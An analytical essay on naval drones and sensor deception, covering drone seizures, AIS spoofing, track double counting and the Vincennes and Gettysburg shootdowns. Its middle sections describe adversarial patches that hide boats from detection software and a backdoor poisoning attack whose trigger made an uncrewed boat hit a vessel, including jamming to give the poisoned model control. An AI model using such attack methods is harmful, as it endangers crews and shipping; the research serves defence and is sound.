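Recalling an uncrewed vessel is little use if it cannot get away. On the night of 29 August 2022, the Iranian support ship Shahid Baziar attached a line to a Saildrone Explorer, a small sailing drone that the US Navy was using for surveillance in the Persian Gulf, and began towing it away. The patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter pursued them. The Iranians disconnected the line and left about four hours later, gCaptain reported, citing the Navy.

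Three days later, the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the water in the southern Red Sea at about 2 p.m. The American destroyers Nitze and Delbert D. Black each launched a helicopter and stayed in contact with the frigate until it released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day. Seapower, also relying on the Navy, reported that the unarmed craft had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane, in an area where such drones had operated for more than 200 days without incident.

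The US Navy recovered all three because crewed ships were close enough to intervene and Iran was not willing to fight over them. The drones carried commercially available equipment and, the Navy said, no sensitive information, which limited the potential loss. But an uncrewed vessel that needs a destroyer within reach frees fewer people and ships for other work than its price suggests.

### The running boat at Lefkada

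On 7 May 2026, Greek fishermen found a black drone boat in a sea cave on the island of Lefkada. The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026) reports that it was moving in circles and that its engine was still running when a launch brought it into a public marina. It had a camera and a Starlink terminal.

The boat was Ukrainian, but experts disagree about its type. Greek officials called it a Magura V3. *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (Schrijver, 2026) notes that a Ukrainian defence outlet thought it looked more like a Magura V5, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton identified it as a variant of another boat, the Kozak Mamay. Sutton also warned that AI had altered many of the photographs in circulation, so identifications based on pictures deserve some caution.

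Reports also conflict on whether the boat carried explosives. On 8 May, The Maritime Executive reported that bomb disposal experts had found detonators but no explosives. The Straits Times' *Greece investigating Ukrainian-made naval drone found in island cave* mentioned three detonators and cited one source who said the boat was loaded with explosives, though the army could not confirm this. Later accounts reported explosives on board. A Greek military source told AFP that the boat held 100 kilograms, according to the Slovak site Topky's *Výbušný nález pri obľúbenom ostrove*, while the Swedish site Nyheter24's *Havsdrönare dök upp i Grekland* (2026) gave a figure of about 70 kilograms. An AP report carried by WTOP cited Greece's public broadcaster as saying that the authorities had destroyed the explosives. The boat was probably armed, since the report of no explosives dates from the first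 day of the inspection, but the quantity remains uncertain.

Greece protested formally, and in June Ukraine apologised. Dubovyk (2026), in *Maritime Tension*, reports that a Ukrainian spokesman blamed circumstances caused by Russian aggression, which leaves the technical cause open. A Greek deputy minister suspected a malfunction, and a maritime security source told Reuters that the boat might have drifted off course after a signal failure or been part of a shipment. The circling doesn't establish the cause, because a programmed loiter, a stuck rudder and a boat bumping around inside a cave could look much the same to a fisherman.

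Whatever went wrong, no safeguard had stopped the engine, and a retired Greek coast guard admiral said the detonators were armed. A timer that shut down the engine and disarmed the detonators after a set period without contact would have reduced the danger. Ukraine may have had military reasons not to fit one, or may have fitted one that failed.

### The underwater drone of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. They described a "complex intelligence and operational action" at dawn and called the drone one of the most modern of its kind, delivered in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Iran Guards say seized unmanned US submarine drone in Hormuz*, 2026). Iranian media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 19-foot vehicle made by Anduril. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in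 Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that the Dive-LD can work for up to 10 days without returning to base and costs about $2.5 million.

Captain Hawkins of CENTCOM said that the US underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying regional waters. He called it an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. He did not initially say whether Iran had it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Says Underwater Drone 'Malfunctioned' After Iran Claimed Capture* (2026). He later said it was "dead in the water" before Iranian forces recovered it, according to Outlook India's *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*.

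The two sides therefore agree that Iran has the drone but disagree about why it stopped. Nobody has independently verified either explanation. The Indian Express' *Iran captures US underwater drone near Hormuz amid ‘biggest wave of attacks’* (2026) notes that Iran has published no evidence of how it located or disabled the vehicle. The simpler explanation is that the drone broke down and Iran took the opportunity to recover it, but the United States has not published evidence of a breakdown either. The two sides' claims about the drone's age may not conflict, because a navy can take delivery of an older model in 2025.

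In 2022, warships had recovered the Saildrones within a day. This time the United States and Iran were at war. Iran took the drone ashore and released close-up footage of its sensors and body panels, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Even if its equipment was unclassified, a survey drone's stored route could reveal which waters interested the Americans, unless the drone had erased the data or encrypted it well.

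The Pentagon's autonomy directive requires protection against tampering only for weapon systems, so other security rules have to cover an unarmed survey drone. A navy should assume that it will lose some vessels intact and give every vessel its own cryptographic keys. If a captured vessel shares keys with the rest of the group, the navy has to replace them on every other vessel in the group, including those it cannot reach.

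## How an enemy deceives sensors and AI recognition

Crews and software build a navy's picture of its surroundings from radar echoes, radio broadcasts and camera images, and an enemy can tamper with all of these from outside. This is usually easier than capturing an uncrewed vessel with working keys and using it to send false reports that other ships would accept.

### How one false track reaches every screen

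Suppose an uncrewed picket ahead of a destroyer mistakes a decoy for an enemy ship. Its software starts a track and sends it to the destroyer. The destroyer's fusion software, which combines reports from different sensors, merges the track with an imprecise radio bearing that points roughly the same way. The data link then distributes the merged track to a frigate and a carrier. Officers on all three ships now see an enemy in the same place, and each can call the others and hear them agree, even though nearly all the evidence comes from one radar on the picket.

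Software has trouble catching such mistakes because radar detections are largely anonymous, as Bath explains in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (2002). The software groups them mainly by position, and one wrong grouping makes the next more likely. Two tracks that pass close together can swap, leaving a "hostile" label on a friendly aircraft. Stricter matching prevents some swaps but creates dual tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. A ship may then fire two salvoes at one target, and operators who know there is only one aircraft lose confidence in the whole picture. An enemy could provoke both errors by mixing decoys with real craft.

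On Link 11 and Link 16, the units agree which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. This keeps duplicates off the network, but a ship too far away to detect the object with its own sensors has to rely on a single unit's report.

Other networks let units pass combined estimates back and forth, and a report can then return to its sender looking like fresh evidence. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, call this "rumor propagation" or double counting. To see the effect, suppose that one contact in ten is hostile, and that a hostile contact is four times as likely as a harmless one to produce a certain report. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four, but a copy adds nothing:

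| Reports received | Chance of a hostile contact if all are independent | Chance if all are copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

An officer who mistakes three copies for three sightings will be almost 90% sure of something that is probably false.

Double counting also makes a wrong position harder to correct, which *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) describes as the overconfidence problem. If a report has a typical error of 200 metres, software that counts it four times will calculate an error of only 100 metres. The ship's own radar, also accurate to 200 metres, might then find the true position 1,000 metres from the track. The software should move the track 500 metres towards that position, but because of the double counting it moves the track only 200 metres.

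One defence is to assume that any two reports might overlap. The usual method, covariance intersection, is a safe default according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), but it loses some precision. Combining two independent reports with errors of 200 metres each should reduce the error to 141 metres, but this method would still give 200. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes a version that loses less precision by treating the independent part of each report separately, but it works only if the software can identify that part.

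The other defence is to record where every piece of information came from. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls this record a pedigree, and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) states that tracking and removing shared information usually takes heavy computation. A simpler version for the CIC would show the number of separate sensors behind each track. But if reading that number adds 2 seconds to an 8-second approval, an officer with 49 seconds can approve four engagements instead of six.

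### Decoys and false echoes

A physical decoy produces a real echo. A small float carrying a metal reflector can look like a much larger vessel on radar, and a cloud of chaff can look like a ship. An electronic decoy receives the radar's pulse and transmits a copy. The radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a copy delayed by 10 microseconds appears 1.5 kilometres farther away than the transmitter.

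Crews can often identify a physical decoy by its behaviour. Chaff drifts with the wind, and a float has no hot engine and may send no radio signals. But these checks take time. A ship at 10 knots covers only about 300 metres in a minute, so an operator may need several minutes to tell it from something adrift, and would not have that long if a decoy imitated a missile.

A second radar in a different place is a good check on an electronic decoy. The false echo appears somewhere along the line from the first radar through the transmitter creating it, and a radar viewing that spot from the side should find nothing there. A second radar also helps locate real targets. According to Bath, a ship's radar can measure distance to within about 20 feet but direction much less precisely, and combining two well-separated radars can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

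An uncrewed picket could carry the second radar, but both radars have to transmit, which reveals both positions. The comparison also needs a dependable link, so jamming the link makes decoys more effective. Bath's calculations suggest that the radios will limit tracking quality if the network loses more than about 1% of its messages.

### Warships that were never there

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so anyone with suitable equipment can report a ship that does not exist or a false position for a real one.

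On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels sailing south of Karlskrona, but none of them was there. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst with SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, noticed an unusual pattern in the messages and searched for it elsewhere. The resulting study, SkyTruth's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), found simulated positions for ships of several navies. According to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, nearly 100 American and European naval vessels had track segments with the same pattern. Bergman confirmed false positions for 15 of them, from seven countries. The other tracks are suspicious, but the pattern alone does not prove them false.

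NPR (2021) noted that some of the false tracks ran through contested waters off Crimea and others through Russian waters. Global Fishing Watch warned that such tracks could spark an international conflict, because they look like evidence of an intrusion that never happened. A navy knows where its own ships are, so the immediate danger is that another government or the public will believe the tracks.

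In a CIC, a real vessel with a false identity is more dangerous than a false track of a ship that does not exist. If a hostile boat broadcasts the name of a fishing vessel, fusion software may attach that name to the boat's radar track and then share the mislabeled track with other ships.

More recent cases suggest that false positions have become routine. On 27 August 2026 the Russian tanker Pirop appeared near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away at the same time. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), a summary of press reports, cites analysts who say that such tankers are trying to avoid both sanctions and Ukrainian drones. The maritime data company Pole Star counted fewer than 200 spoofing incidents a day between 2022 and mid-2024 and regularly more than 400 by 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026). Pole Star sells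 tools for finding these incidents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. About 70% of its cases were crude, with a ship broadcasting a fixed false location. Realistic moving tracks are harder to detect and may be undercounted.

The easiest defence is to compare each broadcast with another source. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that satellite-navigation interference in March 2026 made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, and that MarineTraffic exposed the tracks by comparing them with the headings the ships reported. A warship can also check the broadcast position with its radar, if that position is within range. Some mismatches are accidental. For example, two ships that use the same identity number by mistake look like one ship jumping back and forth.

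Digitally signing AIS messages would stop outsiders from inventing ships. But the navigation engineer Todd Humphreys told NPR that making AIS secure would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of radios, at enormous expense. Signatures would also take up scarce radio time, because a common type is 512 bits long, three times the length of an ordinary AIS position report. And because a signature proves only who sent a message, the crew of a tanker like Pirop could still sign a false position.

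### Hiding a boat from a camera

Cameras with AI recognition offer a check on radar and AIS, but an attacker can design a pattern, called an adversarial patch, that makes the software miss or mislabel an object. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested patches against software for shore cameras that watch for hostile uncrewed boats. Only 261 of the 25,262 images came from a specially assembled set of uncrewed surface vessels. Without patches, the three detectors found these boats 91–96% of the time.

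The patches were added to the pictures only digitally. When the attacker knew the model or a close relative of it, they hid a previously detected boat in 18–29% of attempts. This fell to 5–8% when the target was a different kind of model. In 420 attempts, no patch made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. That is encouraging, but the attempts reused a few dozen pictures, so they are much weaker evidence than 420 independent tests would be. Earlier research had made software label a car as a "bus" more than 90% of the time, including in physical trials.

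Conditions at sea can help either side. Severe glare or spray raised the miss rate in Reifschneider's simulation by up to 22 percentage points. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) tested patches on the HRSC2016 set of ship images and found them relatively unsuccessful, because a patch covers little of a large ship. That test was digital too. Sonar classifiers could have similar weaknesses, but sonar does not detect paint, so a physical attack would have to change an object's shape, material or sound.

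A boat that vanishes from the camera still appears on radar, and software can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching picture. Physical disguise avoids this alarm because the camera still shows a boat. Houthi forces have put dummies aboard uncrewed boats and used fishing boats as camouflage, and recognition software could understandably mislabel such a boat as "fishing".

Reifschneider therefore tested whether a boat moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. A speed check flags a boat that is too fast for its apparent type, and a closing-rate check flags one that is approaching the protected site too quickly. The test combined recorded approaches by harmless vessels with simulated attacks. For boats disguised as pleasure craft that headed straight in at 15–20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate check caught 94–95% and the speed check about 12%. An attacker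 can avoid both checks by approaching slowly or indirectly, but then needs about half an hour to cover the last 6 nautical miles. A late turn towards the site can still cut the warning to a minute or less.

The drawback is false alarms. Together the checks flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. At that rate, a harbour with 200 pleasure craft approaching on a summer day would get about 25 false alarms. If each took 3 minutes to deal with, someone would spend an hour and a quarter on them.

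These results would not transfer directly to a warship under way. A destroyer steaming at 15 knots towards an anchored yacht would exceed the study's limit for pleasure craft, a closing rate of 10.9 knots. The study also used a week of AIS data instead of radar tracks, so it left out radar errors and small boats that do not broadcast.

### Checking the camera against radar and AIS

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested cross-checks on recordings from the University of Plymouth's uncrewed boat Bauza. Separate AI models read the camera, radar and AIS displays. The system raised or lowered its confidence in each contact depending on whether the sources agreed on the contact's position and size. For example, it would lower its confidence in a contact that appeared as a tanker on AIS but had the radar echo of a buoy.

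In 300 scenes without an attack, average confidence in real contacts rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The team then added false contacts digitally. A perfect system would have no confidence in them:

| Attack | Average confidence without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Altered pixels in the AIS and radar displays | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 |
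| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The cross-checks worked perfectly against a single false contact but poorly against several, possibly because false AIS and radar contacts sometimes landed close enough together to confirm each other. If so, an enemy who can falsify two sources at once could use the cross-checks to make false contacts look real. Walter and colleagues assume that convincing false radar contacts are very hard to produce, which is reasonable for criminals but much less so for a navy with electronic warfare equipment.

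Compressing the images worked better against altered pixels, cutting confidence to 0.33, but it can also erase small, distant vessels. The cross-checks raised average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. A boat at 35 knots moves about 3 metres in the extra 0.18 seconds, so the delay matters little.

A more serious drawback is that the system can give real contacts low confidence scores. A low wooden boat with its AIS switched off may appear only on the camera, so the cross-checks would lower its score, yet an attacker might use just such a boat. The Plymouth system displays the score and does not delete the contact, which is a sensible precaution as long as operators treat a low score as a reason to look again.

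### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a recognition model before it goes to sea by altering the examples it learns from, which is called a poisoning attack. The most worrying kind leaves a hidden trigger, so the model works normally in testing and fails only when a particular pattern comes into view.

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) poisoned a collision-avoidance model, ran it aboard an uncrewed boat and displayed the attack's trigger on another vessel. The boat failed to recognise the vessel and hit it. This physical test is much stronger evidence than a digital one that the attack can work at sea, although the paper gives no success rate. The angle of the sun affected the attack, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the trigger and ordinary recognition.

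The result is more troubling because the model takes over when Bauza loses contact with its operators. It continues the mission if the camera shows nothing ahead and loiters if the camera shows an object. An enemy could jam the link to put the model in control, then exploit it while nobody can intervene. Creating a false object would make the boat loiter, and hiding a real one could cause a collision.

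The team's tool for finding poisoned images had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. If a collection contained 100 poisoned images, the tool would flag about 81 images, 71 of them poisoned and 10 clean. Someone would have to inspect all 81, and the tool would miss the other 29 poisoned images. Restricting access to the training data and recording every change is probably a better first defence. It slows the developers down, but it also protects against crude sabotage.

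### Intrusion and hostile testing

The Plymouth researchers showed that they could poison the data if they had physical access to a developer's computer, and Windows 11's antivirus software did not detect their program. They also found known weaknesses in common software for building AI models, though updates would fix most of them. The vessel's recognition system relied on a single camera and had no defences against adversarial attacks.

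The researchers found these problems by red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system as an enemy would. The team first agrees on the limits of the test and gathers information about the system. It then tries the attacks, reports the weaknesses and tests again after the repairs. This takes skilled people and time at sea, and it can be dangerous. For the riskiest trials, the researchers put the same software on a smaller boat and kept manual control of the throttle. A navy would have to repeat the work whenever the software or the enemy's methods changed substantially.

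An intruder who reaches a vessel's internal network could alter the images before the recognition software receives them. Walter and colleagues consider this unlikely because taking control of the vessel would be simpler for someone with that much access. That is true for an attacker who wants a collision, but an enemy navy might prefer to leave the steering alone and change what the vessel reports, since operators would soon notice if the vessel stopped responding to their commands.

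Signed messages would not expose such a vessel, because its keys are genuine. The other ships need an independent sensor that can contradict it. A sensible rule would let a track from one uncrewed vessel alert the crew and point other sensors, but not trigger automatic fire until a second source had confirmed it. Waiting for confirmation could use up the extra time a picket's warning provides. A captain who expects supersonic missiles and knows no friendly aircraft are nearby could reasonably suspend the rule and risk wasting interceptors on a missile that does not exist.

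## How warships came to fire on friendly and civilian aircraft

A crew can also end up with a false picture when no enemy is trying to deceive it. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Both ships had the Aegis combat system, and both captains decided to fire. Vincennes's computers recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew reported it wrongly. The people on watch aboard Gettysburg did not know that the equipment that should have identified the fighter was unreliable.

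### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. New rules issued after the attack on USS Stark the year before allowed captains to fire without waiting for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

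The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the best record of what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the position of every track and the buttons operators pressed at their consoles.

On the morning of 3 July, an Iranian gunboat fired on Vincennes's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery pursued the Iranian boats and opened fire at 09:43 local time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and climbed towards Dubai and the gun battle. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, and its transponder sent the code the airport tower had assigned. Vincennes's crew labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy", as their orders required for aircraft coming from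 Iran.

About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor reported a military IFF code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The code almost certainly came from another aircraft. The supervisor's console read IFF replies from a chosen distance, which did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, it kept reading replies from around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

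One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. Rogers was busy with the gunboats. His forward gun had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one, sending loose gear falling in the combat information center. The crew radioed repeated warnings to the aircraft, mostly on a military distress frequency, and got no reply. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. They also conceded that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

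Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because nobody had detected signals from a fighter's radar. At 09:54:05, with the aircraft about 11 miles away, he turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the aircraft 21 seconds after that. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

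### A climbing airliner reported as diving

The tapes and the crew's memories diverged most sharply on altitude:

| Time | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | 34 nautical miles | 6,160 ft | A possible F-14 |
| 09:52 | 22 | 9,200 ft | One remembered 10,300 ft |
| 09:53 | 15 | 11,000 ft | One remembered 7,700 ft |
| 09:54:22 (launch) | 10 | 12,950 ft | Several remembered 6,000–8,000 ft |
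| 09:54:43 (impact) | 8 | 13,500 ft | Two remembered 7,000 ft |

The reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, then began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated the report whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

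Navy medical experts advising the U.S. Department of Defense investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacker might well dive. Fogarty also offered the simpler explanation that the coordinator may have read out the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. The coordinator may also have confused the two numbers himself. Fogarty recommended further study of stress in such ships, and the Navy later began a research programme on it.

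Some of the false memories may have formed after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, about 33 seconds after impact.

The ship's displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display and compare it with an earlier reading. Rogers left this to the senior air-warfare officer beside him. That officer had such a display in front of him but passed on the reports of a dive without checking the display.

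Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer into the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer as air warfare coordinator. This removed a check on the petty officers' reports, and the officer beside Rogers had to talk to headquarters by radio as well. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar while the new coordinator, struggling with the console, failed to complete the authorisation.

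The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much it mattered that the crew had wrongly reported a dive. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. Crist's view is more convincing, since Rogers had already held his fire once when evidence was missing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers.

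Fogarty nevertheless found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he received and the time he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named one officer whom the inquiry faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In his covering memorandum to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the defense secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

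### What critics added to the official account

The first public account of the shootdown repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour, and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. Without the data tapes, the Pentagon might have kept believing the first account.

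Later critics focused on the gun battle. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* points out that the unclassified report did not mention that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters at about 09:40. Rogers received permission to fire a minute later, after describing the gunboats as closing on his ships. But according to data from Vincennes's computers, the boats did not turn towards the cruiser until 09:42. Crowe did not disclose the time of that turn until 1992. The helicopter pilot also testified that he had flown closer to the boats than the rules allowed.

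The case study relies heavily on David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides and thought Rogers too aggressive. But its main points do not depend on Carlson's opinion. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history command, also places Vincennes in Iranian waters and says this violated standing orders.

The criticism matters because Crowe had put the main blame on Iran for starting the surface fight. If Rogers pressed that fight when he could have held back, he helped create the distraction and time pressure that later excused his decision about the airliner.

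Sides had been tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Carlson judged that it was no threat because it was climbing, its radar was silent and no F-14 was known to have attacked a ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but by Carlson's account in the U.S. Naval Institute study, he still thought it was an F-14 and learned only after the missiles hit that his operators had recognised a commercial code. He did not challenge Rogers because he assumed that an Aegis cruiser had information he did not.

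Cox also gives another explanation for the false report of a dive. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then adopted the number that Sides was using, 4131. The network reused 4474 for an American jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, the crew correctly told him that track 4474 was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's finding that two aircraft did not share one number at the same time does not rule this out.

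The tapes partly support this explanation. They show the other jet flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that some of the crew remembered, while the airliner was flying at 380. But 4474 had disappeared from Vincennes's system before the coordinator began reporting a descent. The mix-up could therefore explain the false speed, but probably not all the false altitudes.

### The night Gettysburg fired on its own aircraft

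In December 2024 Gettysburg, the air-defence commander for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote it at length.

On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected, and the carrier group switched some of its strike aircraft to air defence. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

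Several of the systems that could have told Hodges where the friendly aircraft were had problems:

- Link 16 had worked poorly for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shooting.
- The IFF system failed intermittently. Sometimes it showed old replies, and sometimes it did not match a reply to the right track.
- Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
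- The E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

The watch in the CIC changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but at least two Super Hornets were still approaching the carrier, and Gettysburg's system listed them as "unknown".

Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet, a Super Hornet serving as a tanker, for a cruise missile. The jet's two aviators saw the ship launch a missile and at first assumed it was aimed at a Houthi weapon. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later picked them up. About a minute later, a second missile chased another Super Hornet. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also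 targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the battle watch captain, who could have countermanded the engagement, did not do so for almost five minutes. The two shots were so close together that only a veto within about a minute could have prevented the second, but the longer delay still left other aircraft at risk.

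The cruiser and the carrier group had also had little recent practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. It rejoined three days before the shooting and took no part in planning the strike. Not every unit received the plan for defending the group with aircraft, and the air-defence commander had not fully approved it. One strike-group official told investigators that the group had never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

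Crew members could also have challenged a wrong decision, a practice the Navy calls forceful backup. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* suggests that one operator knew what the aircraft was but did not say so aloud to the captain or the tactical action officer. The other public accounts do not confirm this.

### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The finding about Rogers was almost the opposite, although each captain had acted on a false identification from his own team. The two inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers on the information that had reached him and that he had used, while the TWZ account shows that the later inquiry judged the captain's decision against everything available to him.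 Rogers might also have failed by that standard, because the correct altitude was on a display within reach.

The later standard gives captains a stronger reason to learn about faults in their own ships, but it would be unfair if it let senior commanders avoid blame for sending out a group that had barely trained together. Air Force Times reported that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of that responsibility and wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk. Hodges left command in January 2025. Press reports used the word "relieved", which can mean either a routine handover or a dismissal, and the Navy has kept any punishments secret.

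The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training together, weak backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, although a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis system and begun 15 training initiatives. Those figures don't show whether a new watch would now learn of an IFF failure before it had to make a decision.

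### Why a hidden IFF failure matters

A simple calculation shows how much the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on the equipment. Suppose that 10% of the tracks near a ship are missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. Missiles never reply, and friendly aircraft fail to reply with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent track is a missile is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *f*).

For 1,000 tracks, this gives:

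| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent missiles | Silent friendly aircraft | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 30% | 100 | 270 | 27% |

The screen looks the same whether IFF is working or faulty. An officer who wrongly believes that it is working will be 85% sure that a contact is a missile, when the real probability is 27%. In the earlier example of a ship under serious threat, automatic fire was the better choice when that probability was above 83%, so the same rule for automatic fire would be reasonable with a working IFF system but reckless with a faulty one.

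A second source of identification can make the error worse if it is also failing. Friendly aircraft report their own positions over Link 16, so an officer might check whether a silent track has sent such a report. If each system independently misses 2% of friendly aircraft, a track missing from both has a 99.6% probability of being a missile. If each misses 30%, the probability is only 55%, but an officer who doesn't know the systems are failing could still be almost certain that the track is a missile.

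These percentages are invented, and the public accounts do not give Gettysburg's real failure rate. The calculation also leaves out the crew's mistaken belief that all the friendly aircraft had landed. That belief would have led them to expect almost any unidentified track to be hostile, even with perfect equipment.

### The frigate Hessen and the Patriot batteries

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, on a European Union mission in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a drone it could not identify. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, and it survived because both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea. German officials said the ship had first asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, and that nobody had claimed it. The check was sensible, but it could only work if the question reached the drone's operators or someone who knew about their flight.

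Two earlier cases on land involved much more automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both cases in *Patriot Wars*. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself.

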